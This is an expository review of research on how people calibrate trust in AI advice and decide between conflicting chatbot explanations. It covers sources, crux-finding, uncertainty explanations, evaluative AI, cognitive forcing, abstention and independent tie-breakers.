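Trust in an AI, confidence in one's own answer and willingness to act can change independently. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) measured trust by asking people after each problem how much they trusted the AI to help them, from 0 to 10, and reliance by whether people switched to the AI's answer when their own first answer differed. In one experiment, doctors diagnosed a series of patients with help from a simulated AI that was right about 71% of the time. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

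The AI's general reliability stayed the same while the doctors' trust rose and fell, so some of these changes in trust were unjustified. Srinivasan and Thomason found that showing people reasons why the AI might be wrong helped most when only people whose trust was above 8 saw them. In those moments, overreliance fell by 10% to 23%, depending on the task, and final accuracy rose by 8% to 20%. Showing such reasons every time helped less, and when the AI was overconfident, it left people with high trust worse off than showing none. Doubt seems to help more when it corrects too much trust than when it is constant.

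Someone can trust chatbots the right amount and still be unsure of an answer. Suppose a person asks two chatbots whether a herbal supplement is safe to take with their medicine. The person knows that each chatbot is right about 80% of the time on such questions, and that the two make their mistakes independently. If one says yes and the other says no, the person can still trust both chatbots in general, but their answers to this question cancel out. Someone with no previous opinion should then be 50% sure that the supplement is safe.

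People who are unsure whether a supplement is safe can still decide whether to take it. If a bad interaction would be ten times as harmful as going without the supplement, they should take it only if they are more than about 91% sure that it is safe, so at 50% they should not take it. An experiment that forced them to answer "safe" or "unsafe" would not show that they can make this decision while still unsure.

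### Suspending judgment

Many philosophers would say that readers who can't choose between two equally good explanations are right to have no verdict. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek philosopher of around 200 AD, described skeptics who set opposing arguments against each other until they seemed equally strong. The skeptics then suspended judgment and found that this brought them peace of mind. David Hume wrote in 1748 that a wise person proportions belief to the evidence, which leads to a similar result when the evidence is evenly balanced. A true-or-false test would still mark about half of these readers wrong.

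Suspending judgment differs from being 50% sure. The philosopher Jane Friedman has argued that it is a distinct attitude toward a question that a person treats as open. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of a thousand may be 99.9% sure that it will lose and still leave the question open until the draw. People can also be 50% sure for very different reasons. One reader may have checked every claim in two explanations and found the evidence balanced, while another understood neither. Both should suspend judgment, but the second reader has much more to gain from reading further.

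William James objected in 1896 that people can't put off some questions. When a choice is forced, he argued, leaving the question open is itself a decision and carries a risk of missing the truth. If two chatbots disagree about whether a lump needs a doctor's attention, someone who waits until one argument looks stronger has in practice followed the chatbot that said no. They can suspend judgment about what the lump is, but they still have to decide whether to make an appointment.

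### Are two arguments balanced evidence?

A skilled arguer can make a case against almost anything, which is a weakness of both the skeptics' method and two-sided explanations. When someone tells an AI to argue for and against a claim, two equally polished paragraphs may show only that the AI writes well, and the evidence may still favor one side.

Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a claim is true, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the AI would produce an equally convincing refutation whether the claim is true or false, then by Bayes' rule the refutation should leave the reader at 80%. If the AI can instead write a refutation this good for 60% of false claims but only 30% of true ones, reading it should halve the odds to 2 to 1, or about 67%. The reader should then be less confident, but should still think the claim is more likely true than false.

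Journalism has a similar problem, known as false balance, in which reporters give two sides equal space although the evidence strongly favors one. In 2004, Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff published a study of global warming coverage in leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Just over half of the articles they sampled gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that it was entirely natural, although climate scientists broadly agreed that humans played a part.

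Derek Koehler showed in 2016 that this kind of coverage can mislead people even when they have the facts to correct it. All his participants saw how many experts on a panel of economists had taken each side of various issues, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments distinguished less sharply between issues on which the experts nearly all agreed and issues that divided them.

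A two-sided explanation resembles the pair of comments without the numbers. Koehler's result suggests that warning readers that the AI wrote both sides on request might not fully protect them. However, he studied human experts and measured how much agreement people perceived, not whether they could reach a verdict. A reader who sees only the two paragraphs may not know whether one AI wrote both on request or two AIs really disagree.

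## What helps people reach a justified verdict?

People stuck between two explanations do best when they get new information, such as a passage they can check or the judgment of someone who hasn't seen the AI's answer. Making them think harder helps less reliably. Some aids only make people more confident, so they reach a verdict sooner but no more accurately.

A feature of an explanation is a reason to believe it only if the feature is more common in explanations for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose 80% of explanations for right answers quote their source accurately, but only 40% of those for wrong answers do. If one of two opposing explanations contains an accurate quotation and the other doesn't, the odds that the first is right are 0.8 × 0.6 to 0.4 × 0.2, or 6 to 1. If accurate quotations were equally common in both kinds of explanation, the odds would be even, although a reader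 might still find the quotation reassuring.

### Sources and cited evidence

Sources let people check an AI's facts. Before its main experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* observed 16 people answering factual questions with ChatGPT. One question involved doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and one participant believed its answer until they checked the sources. Across the study, people answered correctly in 11 cases where ChatGPT was wrong, and in 7 of these they had checked sources. But in 4 of the 30 cases where people checked sources, they still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer.

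In the same study, participants became more confident without becoming more accurate. They answered each question, tried some follow-up prompts, and answered again. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. Some said they felt more confident because ChatGPT had repeated its answer, but repetition is weak evidence, since a model can repeat a mistake.

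People use sources more when the sources are easy to reach. Warren and colleagues put two evidence documents on the same screen as the AI's prediction, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. In earlier studies that gave links to outside pages, people clicked on only 10% to 28%. People can also rely on an explanation instead of checking the sources. Participants who saw only a verdict and a percentage opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% to 57% for those who also had a written explanation. Everyone had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much that access improved their decisions.

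The effort needed to check explanations may account for much of this. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less work than solving the problem alone.

The most direct evidence about conflicting explanations comes from a quiz tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), in which 23 experienced trivia players formed teams. On some questions, a team agreed on a guess, saw two AIs' guesses with their explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team guessed nitrogen. One AI reasoned correctly but miscounted, and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence, and the team kept its answer. Anyone with a periodic table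 could have checked this, since boron is element 5, nitrogen is 7 and fluorine is 9.

When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. In one case, a team's guess matched the answer of an AI with 95% confidence. The other AI gave a different answer with only 80% confidence, but a player trusted its citation more because it used the text of the question. The team switched to that AI's answer, which was correct.

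Gor and colleagues also compared 57 features of the explanations. Sound reasoning was among the best predictors of whether an AI was right, while the presence of quotations was among the best predictors of whether a team chose the AI's answer. Use of evidence from the question was the only feature among the best predictors of both, so it seems to be a good reason to prefer an explanation as well as something people notice.

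The 12% figure is a correlation, and AIs may cite clues more often on easier questions. An observer who watched recordings of the games judged that explanations guided only 4.4% of teams' revisions, compared with 54.8% for agreement between the AIs and 35% for the players' own knowledge. Teams rarely used the confidence scores, and were right only 52.3% of the time when they did.

Over the tournament, teams learned which AIs to believe. By one measure, they picked the right AI in 27.1% of disagreements early on and in 75% by the end. An AI's record on similar questions is a good way to decide whether to believe it over another, but someone who asks a chatbot a single question about contract law has no such record.

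Citations can also make a wrong answer more believable. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models highlight key facts in a question and the parts of the answer that used them. The highlighting cut the time people took to check an answer from about 62 seconds to 47 and helped them recognize right answers, but it made them more likely to accept wrong ones. An answer can use all the right facts and still reason badly from them, as the AI that answered "carbon" did.

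### Finding the point of disagreement

Two long explanations may differ on only one point that matters, often called a crux. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a prompt for finding cruxes. A language model writes a debate between two forecasters who disagree about how likely an event is. The debate lasts three or four exchanges, and the forecasters get more specific in each one. The model then lists the factual questions behind the disagreement, each worded neutrally, with two contradictory answers.

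For the two paragraphs about Joe Torre, such a prompt might produce the question "Where does Torre rank in career wins?" and the answers "third" and "fifth". The reader would then only have to look up one number instead of weighing two paragraphs. The question shows the reader where to find a reason to believe one of the paragraphs, but does not provide that reason.

Some points of disagreement are no easier to settle than the original question. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used language models to find where opposing arguments about the risks of AI diverge. In the debate about jobs, the two sides disagree about whether the history of technology is still a useful guide. Readers can't look that up, so they might understand their indecision better but remain undecided.

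No experiment appears to have tested whether people choose better between conflicting AI explanations when they can see the crux of the disagreement. Knowing the crux could save them time with an expert even if they can't resolve it themselves. Someone whose chatbots disagree about an email could ask a lawyer one narrow question instead of handing over both explanations.

### Explaining why the AI is uncertain

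Most AI systems that express uncertainty give a percentage or a phrase like "I'm not sure", without showing where the uncertainty comes from. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLUE, a method that traces a model's uncertainty to particular phrases in the evidence.

The model reads a claim with two or three pieces of evidence. It assigns probabilities to three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or does neither. CLUE measures uncertainty by the entropy of these probabilities, which is −Σ p log p. Probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% have an entropy of 0.39, while three equal probabilities have the maximum, 1.10. CLUE then finds pairs of phrases that mattered to the model's answer, and another model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The first model then writes an explanation that draws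 on the three most important pairs.

Human raters found these explanations more helpful and informative than ones from an ordinary prompt. But the explanations only loosely reflected the model's uncertainty. Sun and colleagues inserted extra words into the text and measured the correlation between how much a word changed the model's uncertainty and whether the explanation mentioned it. The correlation was about 0.10 at best.

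Warren and colleagues tested whether such explanations improve people's decisions. The experiment also appears as a chapter in Jingyi Sun's 2026 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Participants used the AI's prediction 51.8% of the time when they saw an explanation of its uncertainty, 57.8% when they saw an explanation of its verdict, and 54.2% when they saw neither. These differences were not significant, and the type of explanation did not affect people's confidence or trust either.

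One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged this false with 31% certainty. The explanation of its verdict included the useful fact that the source of the claim had actually said a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. The explanation of its uncertainty mostly listed phrases that matched or conflicted, such as the similar "expended to" and "invested in building", so readers could learn from it why the model was uncertain but not much about windmills.

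Some participants also found the uncertainty explanations hard to follow, and one complained that the AI was sometimes "very contradictory and confused". Any benefit of the explanations may have been harder to detect because participants also had the evidence documents and could look for conflicts themselves. Participants saw only one AI verdict per claim, so the experiment doesn't show whether explaining uncertainty would help when two AIs disagree.

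### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). An evaluative system can rule out unlikely answers, but the user chooses which of the remaining answers to examine and sees evidence for and against each. The system doesn't have to recommend one. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a version for skin conditions that shows a doctor several plausible diagnoses, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, with evidence for and against each.

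This evidence can be more informative than two paragraphs that a chatbot writes on request, because its strength can come from the prediction model. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) used weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between a fact's probability if an answer is true and its probability if the answer is false. For example, if 60% of expensive houses and 20% of other houses are in a certain area, an expensive house is three times as likely to be there, so the location's weight in favor of "expensive" is log 3.

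The 302 participants judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, dividing 100 points among the three options according to how likely each seemed. The model's prediction was wrong for half of the houses.

| What participants saw | Agreed with wrong predictions | Disagreed with right predictions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's prediction and the evidence on it | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.29 |
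| The same evidence, with the prediction hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.30 |
| Evidence on all three prices, with no prediction | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.27 |

People who saw evidence on all three prices had significantly better Brier scores than either of the other groups. Compared with the group that saw the AI's prediction, they agreed with the AI 20.6 percentage points less often when it was wrong, but also 6.6 points less often when it was right. If everyone who avoided the AI's mistake had picked the right price, this design would improve accuracy whenever the AI was right less than 76% of the time. But people could also avoid the mistake by picking the other wrong price, so the real break-even point is lower.

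In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices, and some described being torn. One wrote, "Both medium or low could be viable," about a house with equally strong evidence for the two prices. This person chose medium because its evidence was "more balanced", which is a weak reason. Clear evidence could also mislead people. Everyone who saw the evidence on all three prices for another house chose medium, but the right answer was high.

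Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such improvement. 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.200 for people without help, 0.173 for people who saw only the AI's recommendation, and 0.230 for people who used evaluative AI. Leaving the slider at 50% would have scored 0.25, not much worse than evaluative AI. But the differences were not significant, and the averages are noisy because each person made only four estimates. People using evaluative AI took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for people without help.

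The evidence was hidden behind two buttons, and only 57 of the 91 people with evaluative AI clicked at least one in every round. The AI in Kornowicz's experiment was also more accurate, getting 15 of 20 cases right, so people had more to lose by not seeing its recommendation. Neither experiment reports how many people ended up equally divided between the most likely answers, though both collected the probabilities needed to count them.

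### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions interrupt a quick decision so that people think before they accept advice. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with AI. People either had to ask for the AI's suggestion, give their own answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

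The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Cognitive forcing raised this to 27%, but people with no AI found it 49% of the time.

Across all questions, accuracy was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, these figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. With forcing, people avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also missed some of its good advice, much as readers of two-sided explanations did.

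Forcing also made the system seem more complex, and people tended to make more mistakes on the AI's wrong suggestions when they liked and trusted it more. The benefits of forcing varied with people's need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, people with a high need for cognition picked both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. For people with a low need for cognition, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

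Newer results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three kinds of cognitive forcing did not reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing has sometimes made people defer to AI more, and that doctors can develop "alert fatigue". *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can make people perform worse. In *Engaging with AI* by Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), AI-generated questions that prompted people to reflect on diabetes meal plans did not significantly improve accuracy, though each group had only 18 people.

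Thinking first gives people time to find a reason for their verdict, but doesn't ensure that they find one. Many experiments on conflicting advice already make people answer first, including Tsuchiya and Baba's, where confidence still fell after near-even splits. The quiz teams also had to guess first, and when one AI agreed with their wrong guess, they didn't choose the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time. Committing to a wrong answer first can make an AI's agreement look like independent confirmation.

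### Leaving the question open or passing it on

An "undecided" option doesn't give people a reason to prefer either side, but it lets them avoid presenting a guess as a verdict. It is useful if they choose it more often when their verdict would have been wrong. In a study by Warren and colleagues, participants could choose "do more research" instead of using the AI's prediction. They did so for 64% of its wrong predictions and 27% of its right ones. Half of the predictions were right, so for 100 claims, using every prediction would have produced 100 verdicts with 50% accuracy. The participants' choices would have produced about 55 verdicts with 67% accuracy and left the other 45 claims for more research.

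Leaving a claim open is worthwhile only if someone can settle it later, or if a wrong verdict would be worse than none. Judges in Parrish and colleagues' experiment abstained about three times as often when the penalty for mistakes was higher. A fact-checking service could therefore offer an option to abstain and also set the penalty for a wrong verdict according to the harm it would do.

People can also refer the question to an expert. A lawyer who knows the relevant cases has a better basis for judging an emailed acceptance than a person comparing two fluent chatbots. But referral costs money and takes time, and people have to recognize when they need it. Disagreement between two AIs could signal that need, but not when both make the same mistake.

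### An independent tie-breaker

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree, which makes referral automatic. For example, a dermatologist looks at a photograph of a mole and records whether it needs a biopsy. An AI classifies the same photograph, and neither sees the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second dermatologist examines the photograph without the AI's help and decides the case.

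With ordinary AI advice, the first dermatologist would see the AI's answer and decide whether to follow it. Berger and colleagues compared the two procedures on ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The tie-breaking procedure was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

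The difference comes from cases where the first person and the AI disagree:

| When they disagree | Share of all cases | Right with a tie-breaker | Right with ordinary AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 21% | 71% | 34% |
| AI is wrong | 13% | 47% | 80% |

In 100 cases, tie-breakers would settle about 21 of these 34 disagreements correctly, compared with 17 or 18 for people with ordinary advice. People who had already answered tended to stick to their answer, whether or not the AI was right. Tie-breakers had no earlier answer to defend, so they were more likely to side with the AI when it was right. They were worse at catching the AI's mistakes, because people judging independently often made the same ones. But the AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains were larger than the losses.

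If all mistakes were independent, the expected accuracy of the procedure would be:

ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

Here h is each person's accuracy and a is the AI's. The three terms cover cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the tie-breaker agrees, and where only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the final verdict is right 83% of the time.

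The tie-breaking procedure works badly when people alone do little better than chance. In one dataset of hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The formula puts the procedure's accuracy at about 70%, much worse than the AI's. The procedure did worse than AI advice with an explanation in three comparisons, all from this dataset. It did better in 11 of the other 13 and about as well in two.

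The procedure's accuracy depends heavily on the tie-breaker's skill. A tie-breaker from the most accurate third made it 17 points more accurate than ordinary AI advice when the first person was in the least accurate third, and 5.6 points more accurate when the first person was in the most accurate third. A tie-breaker from the least accurate third made it 1 to 3.3 points less accurate than ordinary advice. Hospitals could therefore reserve their senior doctors for disputed cases, which made up 22% to 49% of cases in these datasets.

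Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure by recombining judgments that people had already made without AI help, so nobody knew they were breaking a tie. A doctor who knows that a case is disputed might be more careful, or more reluctant to commit.

Like voting after a debate, the procedure can also produce a verdict while everyone involved remains unsure. In the deepfake dataset, some participants put their slider exactly in the middle, meaning that a video was as likely to be fake as real. The researchers broke these ties by randomly counting each answer as "fake" or "real".

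### Which remedies have faced conflicting explanations?

Most of these remedies have had their main tests with a single AI:

| Remedy | Closest test with people | Conflict between AI explanations? |
|---|---|---|
| Source passages | Fact-checking with one AI | No |
| Citing specific evidence | Quiz teams with two AIs | Yes, when the AIs disagreed |
| Stating the crux | None known | No |
| Explaining uncertainty | Fact-checking with one AI | No |
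| Evaluative AI | House prices and incomes | Partly: one system gave evidence on both sides |
| Thinking first | Meals with one AI | No |
| "Undecided" option | Opposing arguments written by people | Partly: the people stood in for AIs |
| Independent tie-breaker | One person against one AI | No |

The quiz is the closest match to having two chatbots that disagree, but its players were experts and had to give an answer. Citations may have helped them choose the right side without reducing their indecision.

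An independent tie-breaker could also settle a disagreement between two AIs. Someone whose chatbots disagree about an email could show a lawyer the email and ask for an opinion before mentioning either chatbot's explanation. If the lawyer read the explanations first, the more fluent one might influence the answer.
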